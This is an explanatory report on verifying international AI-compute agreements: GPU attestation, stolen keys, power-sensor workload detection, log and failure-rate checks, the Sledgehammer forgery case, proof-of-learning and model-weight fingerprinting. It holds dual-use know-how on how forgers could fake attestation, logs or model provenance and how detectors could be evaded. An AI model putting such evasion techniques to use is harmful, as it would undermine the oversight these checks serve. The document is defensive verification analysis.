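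4. **Measurement.** The chip puts that number into a report along with hashes of its firmware and settings. A report has room for 64 such records, and it also identifies the firmware and driver versions.
5. **Signature.** The chip signs the report with the second key.
6. **Check.** The checker follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, using a separately obtained copy of the root in case the machine under test supplies a false one. The checker also asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates, verifies the signature and the random number, and compares the hashes with the values that Nvidia publishes for approved firmware.

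A fuller check includes the server's ordinary processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which an Intel processor signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and the checker examines this together with the AI chip's report. The two reports can identify the software environment in which a job started. They would not normally show what a user did there afterwards, and the same environment may be able to both train and run models.

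### What a valid report leaves open

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything the company's checking software reports about a chip, including the hardware model, device identifier, firmware and driver versions, the status of each certificate, and whether the random number matched. The list has no field for the chip's location, owner or workload.

| Question | What a valid report from the chip establishes |
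|---|---|
| Did a genuine Nvidia chip sign it? | Yes, unless somebody copied the key or Nvidia certified a false one |
| Which model and firmware? | Yes, on the same condition |
| When? | Only if the Examiner can date the challenge |
| Where was the chip? | Nothing |
| Who owned or rented it? | Nothing |
| What was it computing, and for how long? | Nothing |

A random number in a signed report shows that the report is recent only to the person who chose the number. If inspectors send a number on March 3 and get it back in a signed report, they know that the chip signed the report after they sent the number. An Examiner who reads the same exchange in December can't rule out that the accuser chose the number in November. An unpredictable number from a public source, such as a lottery draw, would show that the report is no older than the draw. To show that the report is no newer than March,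 the accuser would also need to have lodged a hash of it with somebody independent at the time. If the file includes no such number, the report could come from any day in the chip's life.

The driver version gives a rougher check. If a report supposedly signed in March lists a driver that Nvidia first released in June, the date is wrong.

An accuser may submit only a document certifying that the check succeeded. The Examiner should ask for the chip's original report, all the certificates and the random number, and repeat the check. The Examiner should also read the individual results, because Nvidia's software adds a warning when the company has put a certificate on hold and separately records whether the chip's debugging functions were on.

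### Who else could have signed

A state facing a fabricated accusation has to worry that somebody else signed in its chips' name. There are three main suspects.

**A thief** may have copied a key. Security researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that the confidentiality of current confidential-computing chips is unlikely to withstand every state. A signature made with a stolen key is valid, so examining the signature won't expose the theft. A stolen report-signing key looks out of date once new firmware gives the chip a new one, but a stolen copy of the fused secret stays current for the chip's lifetime.

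A rival could fabricate evidence without stealing a signing key. It could buy a genuine chip on the open market, obtain a genuine report from it, and claim that the chip was in the accused state's data center. The signature, certificates and firmware would all pass the checks. The same problem arises if the accused state once owned the chip and later sold it.

**The maker** has the most power. Nvidia issues the certificates, publishes the approved firmware values, and runs the service, described in its *API Documentation*, that reports whether a certificate is still valid. Anyone who controlled all these functions could certify a chip that never existed, or discredit a real one by revoking its certificate just before the accused state relied on it. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has done either. But Nvidia is an American company, so if the United States accused China, China would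 have to trust a company subject to its accuser's laws.

A second company's approval may not be an independent check of the AI chip. Intel's attestation service checks the report from the Intel processor, but it forwards the Nvidia chip's report to Nvidia and includes Nvidia's answer in its result. The result then carries both companies' names, although only Nvidia has checked the AI chip's report.

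*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security problems with relying on features built into chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya advises against trying to build a complex processor that two rival states would both trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, with no extra circuits, and that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Taking a chip apart therefore can't settle the accused state's doubts about its maker.

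### Testing a signed report

No single test covers all of these possibilities, so the Examiner should use several:

| Test | Stolen key | Chip owned by someone else | False certificate from the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number against sales records | No help, since the accused did buy the chip | Strong if the records are complete | Useful if distributors kept their own records |
| Live challenge to the chip | Little help, since the real chip also answers | Strong if the chip turns up elsewhere | Useful if nobody can produce the chip |
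| Revocation list | Helps only if the maker knows of the theft | No help | No help |
| Search for duplicate identities | Strong if the real chip also left reports | No help | Strong if the maker copied a real chip's identity |
| Public append-only record | Exposes backdating | Exposes backdating | Exposes backdating |
| Outside sensor at the alleged site | Strong if it was recording at the time | Strong if it was recording at the time | Strong if it was recording at the time |

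For a **live challenge**, an inspector should connect to the chip directly, because somebody could forward a remote challenge to a chip in another country. The inspector chooses the random number and compares the identity in the response with the one in the file. A match shows that the accused state has the chip now, but not where it was in March or who signed the earlier report. The result is more informative if the chip is found in a third country, in a laboratory whose owner has had the chip since before the alleged run. If nobody can find the chip, the accuser may say that the accused state hid it, and the Examiner would need sales records to show that the chip ever existed.

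A signing key may have been stolen even if its certificate hasn't been revoked, since a careful thief would try to keep the theft secret. If the maker has revoked the certificate, the report may still be true, because the revocation may have come long after the report and for an unrelated reason. The Examiner should ask when and why the certificate was revoked, and keep dated copies of the answers and of the approved firmware values in case the maker later changes them.

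**Duplicate identities** are the best sign of a stolen key. A chip has only one set of firmware at a time, so if two reports from the same hour give the same identity but different firmware, at least one did not come from that chip. This test works only if the accused operator has its own reports to compare, so an innocent operator has good reason to challenge its chips regularly and store the signed reports, even if no agreement requires it.

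The stored answers are more convincing if the operator publishes their hashes in a **public append-only record**, where people can add entries but not remove them. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, explains what such a record can and can't guarantee for a different kind of AI work. Nobody can alter or backdate an entry, but whoever made it may have recorded an output that the computation never produced, copied one from an unrelated job, or left out an inconvenient one. If an accuser published a report's hash in March, that shows only that the report existed by then, and a forger who planned ahead could have done the same.

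### Can a chip show where it is?

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) confirms that Nvidia's attestation does not cover a chip's physical location. Investigators can estimate it by timing the chip's answer to a challenge. A signal covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, so if a server receives a signed answer 4 milliseconds after sending the challenge, whatever signed it was at most about 400 kilometers of cable away. Repeating the test from servers in other cities can narrow the area.

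A short delay is evidence that the signer was nearby. Congestion or a deliberate pause can slow any answer, so a long delay isn't evidence that the signer was far away. The method also can't distinguish two data centers in the same city. Its most important limitation is that it locates only the key, which a thief could copy and keep on an ordinary computer near the accused state's data center. Even a genuine measurement reaches the Examiner only as a log entry, so the Examiner needs to know who ran the timing servers and whether they signed their results.

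*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* proposes an alternative that doesn't rely on a key from the maker. The method identifies each chip by small differences in how quickly it reads its memory, and a separate check adds the chip's position on the network. Somebody would have to record the chip's timing before the dispute. The Examiner could then recognize the chip in a way that neither Nvidia nor a key thief controls.

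### Sensors outside the chip

A sensor on the power cables does not rely on the operator's software or the maker's keys. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the cables supplying a single Nvidia H200, which is similar to the H100 but has more memory, and recorded changes in the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 AI models, both in training and in use, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle chip.

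They then trained a program to sort the recordings into AI training, inference and everything else. It was right 97 percent of the time on models it had not been trained on. AI training stood out mainly when the chip updated the weights. This step draws noticeably less power, and they expect it to depend more on memory speed than on arithmetic. The useful detail was mostly below 20,000 cycles a second, still far too fast for telemetry or a billing meter to record. A forger who invented once-a-second telemetry for this chip would therefore also have to explain a far more detailed record.

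The coil doesn't respond to steady current, so it can't confirm the wattage in a log. The Examiner would need an ordinary power meter for that. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that using the coil would require access to the hardware and probably inspectors on site all the time. They tested only one chip. Their recordings are public, so the Examiner can quickly check whether a similar trace in a file was copied from them.

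Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published on November 24, used a similar coil, also on one H200, but trained a program only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. The permitted work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, all with one small model. The program flagged every five-second window of openly run training in the first set of recordings. On a later day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of windows in which the chip was generating text and 0.1 percent of idle ones.

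Rahman and Tajdari tested the widest range of hardware, but they relied on the chips' own counters. They collected 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models and classified them in 30-second windows with 98.2 percent overall accuracy.

| Study | Readings | Chips | Training correctly flagged | Other work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own counters, once a second | Nine models | 98.9% | 3.06% |
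| Gargiulo and Kulp | Coil on the power cables | One H200 | 94–100% of ordinary training | Not given separately; 97% accuracy overall |
| Kimpson | Coil on the power cables | One H200 | 100% of openly run training | 0.6% generating text, 0.1% idle |

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, the program was about 32 times as likely to flag a window of training as a window of other work. If the readings are genuine, a flag is good evidence about one chip over half a minute. But if the same error rate held for 16,000 chips doing lawful work, the program would wrongly flag about 490 of them at any moment. As with the windows of a site's power record, the accuser should supply the results for every chip, not only the flagged ones. The accuser should also say which chips the program learned from, because programs that learned from a single consumer chip were often wrong more than half the time on data center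 chips, while those that learned from eight chip models scored above 99 percent on the ninth.

In Kimpson's test of continuous monitoring, the system sounded an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows were suspicious. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The system raised no false alarm while the chip was generating text, but that part of the test was so short that the true rate could be as high as six an hour. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 16,000 chips would produce about 1,800 an hour.

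### How a sensor could incriminate an innocent operator

Kimpson also ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published programs on the new recordings. The program trained only on ordinary work misclassified 2.4 percent of prompt-reading windows as training. The other, which was also trained on disguised training, misclassified all of them. The recordings came from one short run of one small model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other sites. Still, the results are direct evidence that making a detector harder to evade can make it much more likely to flag innocent work, so the Examiner should ask which version an accuser used.

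Kimpson's own method fails in a different way. It compares each window with a reference set of recordings of permitted work, so the result depends on what that set includes. When Kimpson left out prompt reading, the program flagged all prompt reading. In a separate test, the reference came from about four minutes of text generation on a single day, and the program flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days. An inspector could produce a false accusation this way through carelessness or by deliberately omitting a lawful job.

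The Examiner can find out by having the operator repeat every declared job under observation, just as it would to test a rhythm in a site's power record. Kimpson recommends recording the reference over several days with witnesses present, then testing it on permitted work that the program hasn't seen. The Examiner should ask for evidence that the accuser did both.

An alarm from Kimpson's system means only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not have been training. Undeclared calculations unrelated to AI kept the alarm on 99.8 percent of the time, and their scores fell in the same range as those of training. The system also flagged a run that computed every change to the weights but discarded them all, so no model resulted. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which prompts questions for the operator but is not a finding of guilt.

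A sensor is independent only if neither the accuser nor the accused can rewrite its readings. If the accuser owns the sensor and keeps the only copy of its recordings, those recordings are no more trustworthy than an unsigned log. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026), which estimates how much hidden work a power record could conceal, assumes that nobody can forge the record. It also notes that a power meter alone cannot confirm that a declared job ran.

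### Signatures that need both sides

Nuclear negotiators faced this problem long before AI, because a monitoring station on one country's soil reports to another, and each country fears that the other will falsify the data. Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described a solution in his 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. Each party adds its own authentication to the same data and has to trust only the part it contributed. An undetectable forgery would require all of them to cooperate. None of the data has to be secret, and an outside arbiter can check the result.

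If Simmons's scheme were applied to AI, a power sensor could carry one key from the accused state, one from its rival and one from the agreement's technical body. A reading would count only with all three signatures, so the rival could not fabricate a reading alone. This would protect the accused state much better than a maker's key, which that state has no part in creating. But the scheme protects data only against forgery and alteration. It would not reveal that somebody had moved the sensor to another cable or staged a misleading load.

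The type of signature also matters. A conference poster by Mukhortova, on inspections under the nuclear test ban treaty, compares digital signatures with codes based on a shared secret. The same key makes and checks a shared-secret code, so anyone who can verify a reading could also have forged it. Such a code can protect data from outsiders, but if the two key holders disagree, it can't show which of them wrote the reading. With a digital signature, the Examiner can check a reading without being able to forge one.

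Sandia National Laboratories (2014) describes how the treaty's monitoring stations sign their data and also keep their equipment in locked enclosures with switches that report any intrusion. Analysts watch for sudden changes in the background signal and compare each station with the rest of the network. A site with several sensors could use the same approach, since a false reading from one should differ from the readings of nearby sensors.

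Cankaya's design gives both sides a copy of the evidence from the start. Devices on the data center's network cables compute hashes of everything that passes in or out. A passive splitter, essentially fused strands of glass, sends the same hashes to the operator and the foreign verifier, and each stores them with its own time stamp. The operator keeps the underlying data and recomputes the hashes, so it would notice at once if the verifier's device produced a false one. If an accuser later presented network traffic that supposedly left the building in March, that traffic would have to match a hash that both sides had held since March.

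In this arrangement, each side relies on its own processors, so neither has to trust the other's. The shared parts are optical components simple enough for both to inspect. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus modest materials.

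The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes two other possibilities: power meters that detect tampering and sign their own measurements, and neutral data centers that rival states would build and guard together. Experts disagree widely about whether and when verification hardware could work between states. The most optimistic estimate the board reports is two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it is impossible. Ansari cites an estimate that metering built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

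Even a good system will produce mismatches when no one has forged anything. Cankaya notes that a failed hash comparison may come from attempted cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flips a single bit, and that no one can tell which from the mismatch alone. The two sides would need to test the equipment beforehand to learn how often it fails by accident, and to agree on what the operator must disclose after a failure. Otherwise a rival could present an ordinary malfunction as proof of a violation.

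## Testing job logs and training records

Few sites have hardware that signs its readings, so an accuser's most detailed evidence about a training run will probably be ordinary logs, which anyone with a text editor can write. But a large run leaves many records of the same events, made by different programs and people. The Examiner can check whether these records agree and recalculate some of the numbers in them.

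In each training step, the chips process one batch of data. The training program records the step's number, its duration and the loss, which is the model's error.

| Record | Who or what makes it | What it should agree with |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler entries | Program that assigns chips to jobs | Every start and restart |
| Step times and loss | Training program | Chip count, model size, amount of data |
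| Checkpoint list | Storage system | Model size; the step at which each restart resumes |
| Error reports | Chip drivers and server monitors | Every unplanned stop |
| Staff messages | Engineers | Serious failures and changes of plan |

A failure during training leaves traces in several of these records. When a fault interrupted the training described in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), an engineer had to send a new job to the scheduler. In the 504-chip run described in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), operators found failures mainly through numbered fault codes that Nvidia's driver wrote to each server's system log. The system in *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) records when each phase begins and ends, including start-up, training, checkpointing and recovery. A forger who invents one crash therefore has to invent a fault code,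 a gap in the training steps, a new scheduler entry and a return to an earlier checkpoint, all with matching times. The site's power use should also dip at the time of the crash, and the utility may hold a record of that power use.

### Recalculating the run

The duration of a step follows from the size of the model and the cluster:

seconds per step = 6 × weights × tokens per step ÷ (chips × speed achieved per chip)

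Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weight.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest model, with 405 billion weights, on 16,384 H100s, processing about 16.8 million tokens per step at 400 teraFLOP/s per chip. The formula gives 6.2 seconds per step for that run. If the invented file described the same model and batch size, its 16,000 chips would need about 6.4 seconds per step at 40 percent utilization, but they would have to finish each step in 2.1 seconds to perform 10^26 FLOP in 60 days.

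Step times should also fit the site's power record. A 6.2-second step repeats at 0.16 Hz, well below the frequencies that Kimpson and colleagues' detector searches. If a file combines six-second steps with power draw that rises and falls once a second, the accuser should explain what repeated six times within each step. Data exchanges between chips may be the cause, since they can happen several times per step.

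Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American AI company Reflection, describes a model with 501.3 billion weights that uses 23.4 billion per token. The smaller number belongs in the formula, and using the larger one would make the run look 21 times as big. With 23.8 trillion training tokens, the total is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Examiner can check that total against the hardware figures, which are 6,144 chips, 21.9 days, 18 percent average utilization, and 77 percent of the time spent on work that Reflection kept. These give 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so genuine figures can disagree by nearly 10 percent.

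Checkpoint size depends on all the weights, including those that a given token does not use. So that training can resume, programs commonly save a 32-bit copy of each weight and two 32-bit running averages used to adjust it, a total of 12 bytes per weight. A full checkpoint of Beam would take about 6 terabytes. The weights alone, saved at 16 bits each, would take about 1 terabyte. If a list shows 2-terabyte checkpoints for this model, the Examiner should ask for the code that saved them, because some programs save space by storing the averages less precisely.

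The loss is harder to check. Scaling laws describe how it falls as models and datasets grow, often in this form:

loss = floor + A ÷ weights^α + B ÷ tokens^β

The floor is error that no amount of training removes, and researchers estimate all the constants from smaller runs. The constants depend on the data and on how the software divides text into tokens, so one laboratory's published law may not fit another's run. With the alleged data and code, the Examiner could train several small models and extrapolate. Meta used a similar method, with runs of up to 10^22 FLOP and help from older models, to forecast its 405-billion-weight model's score on a set of science questions, and its forecast was only slightly low. A loss far below such a forecast would be good evidence of fabrication, but a loss close to it is weak evidence that the run took place, because a forger can use the formula too.

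Smaller irregularities are harder to invent consistently. Meta's training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the chips slowed in the midday heat. A log from a site with similar cooling might show the same pattern, and the slowdown should come around midday local time at the alleged site.

### Where are the failures?

In most large runs, one broken chip or cable stops the whole job. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. At that rate, the invented cluster would have had about 500 interruptions in 60 days.

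Newer rates vary widely. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips. They also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 would fail every 18 minutes, which is nearly three times as often per chip. Reflection counted 103 recoveries during its 21.9-day run. The last column below scales each rate by chip count and time, assuming eight chips per server where necessary:

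| Source | Reported rate | Interruptions expected in 60 days on 16,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 466 in 54 days on 16,384 chips | 510 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 chips | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 280 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 chips | One every 18 minutes | 770 |
| Reflection, Beam | 103 in 21.9 days on 6,144 chips | 730 |

Even a cluster ten times as reliable as the best of these would average 28 interruptions in 60 days. If failures were independent, the chance of having none would be less than one in a trillion. Real failures come in bunches, so that figure is only a guide, but a 60-day log with no interruptions cannot be a complete record of an ordinary run.

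The log could still be an honest extract, since an analyst may have exported only the completed steps. The Examiner should ask for the scheduler entries and error reports from the same days. The software may also have kept training through the failures. Salpekar and colleagues describe a system that divides the chips into groups and restarts only the faulty group while the others continue. The log would then show few complete halts, but the amount of data per step would fall whenever a group was missing.

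The test is much weaker for a small site. Twelve-day runs on a thousand chips would average between three and ten interruptions, and at the lower rate about one run in 30 would have none. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) used 11 months of records from two clusters to model how the time between failures depends on the number of chips, which would help an Examiner estimate how many interruptions to expect at sites of other sizes.

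A forger who knows about failures can add some to the log, so the Examiner should look at what happens after each one. A restarted job goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. If it also returns to the same place in the data, as Beam's did, the raw log should contain those step numbers twice, with nearly the same losses. Beam's median delay before the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes, and the median time to regain 90 percent of normal speed was 34 minutes. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it fully recovered its speed. A log in which every restart returns immediately to full speed is probably fabricated.

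Staff messages should be uneven too. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, so a worried message about every crash would be suspicious. But staff should exchange many messages when they investigate corrupted calculations. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days.

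The Examiner should not expect perfect arithmetic, however, even in genuine records. Meta's table of failures lists 148 faulty chips as 30.1 percent of the 419 unexpected interruptions, when the correct share is 35.3 percent. The same error carries over into the text, which attributes 58.7 percent of the interruptions to chip-related failures, when the counts give 64 percent.

### The Sledgehammer case

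A record's numbers can all be consistent even when it contains something that did not exist on the record's stated date. This happened in Turkey's Sledgehammer case, which began in 2010 when the newspaper *Taraf* reported an alleged military plot from 2003. Prosecutors said officers had planned to bomb mosques in Istanbul and use the disorder to overthrow the government. Much of their evidence was on CDs that the journalist Mehmet Baransu gave them, a hard disk from a naval base and a flash drive from an officer's home. In 2012 a court convicted 325 people.

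That year the chief defendant's daughter and her husband published findings by a forensic company, Arsenal Consulting. *New evidence of forgery in the Sledgehammer case* (2012) quotes Arsenal's conclusion that at least 76 documents on CDs 11 and 17 had forged dates. The documents were supposedly last saved and burned to CD in 2003, but they contained references to the Calibri typeface and to file formats that Microsoft introduced with Office 2007. Arsenal dated the CDs to mid-2006 at the earliest.

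The traces were easy to miss. According to Boston University's account of the work, the files did come from a version of Word available in 2002. The analysts found the reference to Calibri only at the lowest level of the files, and one of them spent weeks questioning Microsoft staff and testing old software to confirm what it meant. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish court acquits remaining military officers over alleged coup plot* reports that the text also referred to a pharmaceutical company by a name the company did not adopt until 2008.

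According to Turkey's top appeals court, Yargıtay (2021), the first trial court accepted that the contradictions existed. The trial court suggested that the defendants might have updated some documents later, and might have planted other errors in case they were ever tried. It added that few documents were affected and that the convictions did not rest on them.

The first answer would be reasonable for a file on a working computer, but it doesn't work for a CD supposedly burned in 2003 unless somebody also falsified the CD's date. The second is worse because it treats every sign of forgery as evidence of guilt, so no defendant could rebut it.

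In 2014 the Constitutional Court found that the trial had been unfair, partly because the judges had accepted all the prosecution's expert reports and rejected all the defense's without giving adequate reasons. It did not decide whether the files were genuine. Hürriyet Daily News' *236 acquitted in Balyoz coup case* reported that the prosecutor at the retrial said the digital data was not evidence. The retrial court acquitted all 236 defendants in March 2015. It found that CDs 11 and 17 were certainly forged and strongly suspected that the rest were too. Somebody had faked the handwriting on the two CDs by copying letters from a general's notebook. One CD also held an altered version of a real document, whose signed original dated from before the government took office.

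The officers had held a real planning seminar in March 2003, and the defendants accepted that the recordings of it were genuine. In 2021 Yargıtay overturned seven of the acquittals based on those recordings, and criticized the retrial court for rejecting the digital files as a class. A court sentenced six of the seven officers in 2023, with one judge dissenting, and the seventh died, according to Turkish Minute's *Turkey’s top appeals court upholds sentences of 6 retired officers*. The appeal failed in April 2025. Critics still dispute the case's legitimacy, but an Examiner could easily meet the same mixture of forged documents and genuine recordings.

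Training logs list the versions of dozens of programs, so they offer many chances for this kind of test. For example, Reflection found that version 2.27 of NCCL, Nvidia's software for communication between chips, left a job hanging when a network card failed, instead of reporting an error. Version 2.28 fixed this. If a log lists version 2.27 but records an error promptly after a network card fails, the mismatch needs an explanation, such as a local workaround.

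An anachronism, such as a trace of software released after the training run, helps date the Examiner's copy of a log, but that copy may be newer than the original. If an analyst opened a 2026 log in 2027 software and saved it again, the file could contain traces of the newer software without being forged. Such traces are strong evidence against the file only if the accuser says it has not been changed since the run. Finding no anachronisms proves little, because a careful forger can use old software on a computer with its clock set back.

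### Hashes lodged during the work

Hashes of an operator's logs can expose a later forgery only if outsiders received them while the work was going on. One workable arrangement has three steps:

1. Every hour, the operator's software combines the new log entries with a secret random number and the previous hour's hash, and hashes the result.
2. The operator sends the hash to several outsiders, such as the agreement's technical body and a rival state, which record when it arrived.
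3. In a dispute, the operator hands over the entries and random numbers for the disputed hours, and the Examiner recomputes the hashes.

The hash does not reveal the log. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a short, predictable entry and hash the guess to see whether it matched. Each hash is computed partly from the previous one, so changing one March entry would change every later hash.

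If the accuser's March log does not match the lodged hashes, the accuser could reply that the operator kept two logs and lodged only the innocuous one. The lodged log should therefore account for every chip in every hour, like the register in Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting. The accuser's log would then contradict the lodged log about what the same chips were doing at the same time, and the Examiner could use the power record to help decide between them.

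The hash of a log, like that of a signed report, shows when the log existed but not whether it is true, so an operator planning a violation could lodge false logs on time. An intruder could also add false entries to a genuine log just before the software hashes it, and the hash would make them look authentic. The operator's best protection is to compare its logs with other records every day, while it can still find out who wrote the entries.

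### Re-running part of the training

Proof-of-learning checks the computation itself. The trainer keeps checkpoints, the code and the exact order of the data. A verifier picks some stretches between checkpoints, reruns them and sees whether each arrives at the next saved checkpoint. The trainer should submit hashes of the whole record before the verifier chooses. Otherwise, the trainer could prepare only the stretches it knows will be tested. If 5 percent of the stretches are false, 60 random checks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

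Repeating 1 percent of the invented 60-day run would occupy 1,000 H100s for nearly ten days. The verifier also needs the accused state's data and code, which that state may be willing to release only to a data center that both sides trust.

Re-running a genuine training job seldom reproduces the original results exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The verifier therefore has to allow some difference, and a forger can try to stay within it. Salpekar and colleagues obtained identical checkpoints from repeated runs on single servers, but only by turning off some of the faster routines. They used the method to find faulty hardware, including a server that had made 32 neighboring weights, out of 2 trillion, jump to enormous values during one run. A genuine record containing such an error would fail the test.

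A forger may also be able to make checkpoints, data or code that pass the sampled checks without doing the full training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting such tricks as an open research problem, so passing the checks is not yet strong evidence that the whole run took place.

The biggest weakness of a re-run as a test for framing is that success shows only that somebody trained the model. A rival could do a real training run in its own data center, replace the server names in the records and present them as the accused state's. The loss, checkpoints and failures would all look right because they would be real. Under the MIRI draft, though, a rival that did this with a run above the limit would itself be committing the violation it alleged.

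## What leaked model weights can and cannot prove

A file may include a copy of a model said to come from the alleged run. If the model works, its weights prove that somebody trained it, but not who did so, where or when. A rival can therefore present a genuine model trained elsewhere as the accused state's, and testing whether the model is genuine will not expose the false claim.

The weights can still contradict the rest of the evidence. The model may be a modified copy of a public one, be too small for the alleged number of FLOP, or describe events that happened after the run supposedly ended. The Examiner should begin by running the model on ordinary questions, since anyone can fill a file of the right size with random numbers.

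### Is it a copy of a public model?

Developers have published the weights of many models, and anyone can download one, train it a little further and rename it. If the leaked model was made this way, somebody else did most of the training. The accused state might then not have violated the MIRI draft, which allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that existed when the agreement began.

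Public records are a poor guide to which models are related. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, have no documented parent model. Nobody verifies the parents listed for the rest.

The weights themselves are much better evidence. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, devised a test for whether two models grew from the same random starting weights. It relies on the fact that a layer of a model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. If somebody swaps two units along with their connections, the model's output stays the same. Unit 5 in one model therefore has no reason to resemble unit 5 in an independently trained model more than it resembles unit 900. In a copy that has had further training, unit 5 usually still resembles the original unit 5. The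 test has five steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Pair each unit in the first model with one in the second, making the total similarity as high as possible.
3. Calculate how closely the order of the paired units agrees.
4. Convert the result into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the models are independent.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

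The third step uses a rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × Σ d² ÷ [h × (h² − 1)]

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between the two members of a pair. The value of r is 1 if every unit pairs with its counterpart and close to 0 if the models are unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture. The 69 related pairs all had p-values below 10^−307, while the p-values of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread between 0 and 1, as they should be. One of the related models was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its original training.

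The examiner chooses the false alarm rate by setting a cutoff. With a cutoff of one in a thousand, comparing the leaked model with 2,000 unrelated public models would produce about two false matches. A cutoff of one in a billion would almost certainly produce none and would still have caught every related pair in the study.

Two models can also be built the same way without either being a copy of the other. To check that the test doesn't mistake such models for copies, the researchers trained a pair on the same data with the same method, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The test found no relationship at any of four stages of training. One of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is about what chance would produce. This is another reason to avoid a loose cutoff.

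Someone hiding a model's origin can shuffle its units, which defeats this version of the test. Zhu and colleagues wrote a second version that compares two parts of each layer that must be shuffled together. It also works on models with different architectures, and it identified which layers of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 had gone into a smaller model. It still found the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. But the second version has no mathematical guarantee. Its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like proper p-values, but 141 pairs are far too few to confirm a false alarm rate of one in a billion.

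Neither version of the test can distinguish a parent model from its child, or either from a sibling. The test has already confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2. But the weights did not show who had modified Llama 2. The public knows it was Mistral because the company's chief executive acknowledged the model.

Newer tools make such comparisons faster or more detailed. Bin Adil and Aamir's program reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of the whole file, gives a probability for its verdict, and returns no verdict when the evidence is unclear. For a model made by averaging several others, it can estimate how much each contributed. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to distinguish models that share a base from those that only belong to the same series, which can decide a dispute.

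The Examiner should also ask for comparisons with unpublished models, especially the accuser's. If the leaked model shares its starting weights with a model the accuser never released, either the accuser supplied the leaked model or the accused state stole the unreleased one. The accuser is unlikely to volunteer that comparison, so an agreement could require every laboratory to deposit fingerprints of its large models with the technical body in advance.

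### The Pangu dispute

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of a model called Pangu Pro MoE, saying that it had trained the model on its own Ascend chips. On July 4 an anonymous entity called HonestAGI posted a paper about the model on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The paper used a weaker statistical test and concluded that Huawei had instead built Pangu from Qwen-2.5 14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

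In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the weights vary in each layer, for four sets of weights that control how a model relates the words in a text. This gave four curves per model, and they correlated the curves of different models. Pangu and Qwen had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

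The paper's figures weaken its conclusion. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so models made with similar methods can score nearly as high as Pangu did. Each curve has only one point per layer, a few dozen in all, and neighboring layers tend to be alike, so two curves can match closely if both happen to rise and fall at about the same depth.

The researchers did show that the curves persist when a copied model is modified. They barely changed when Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 further, and they stayed similar when Alibaba converted an older Qwen model into a mixture of experts, a design like Pangu's that uses only some of its weights for each token. These examples suggest that the test would detect a copy, but they don't show how often it would wrongly flag an independently developed model, and the paper gives no false alarm rate.

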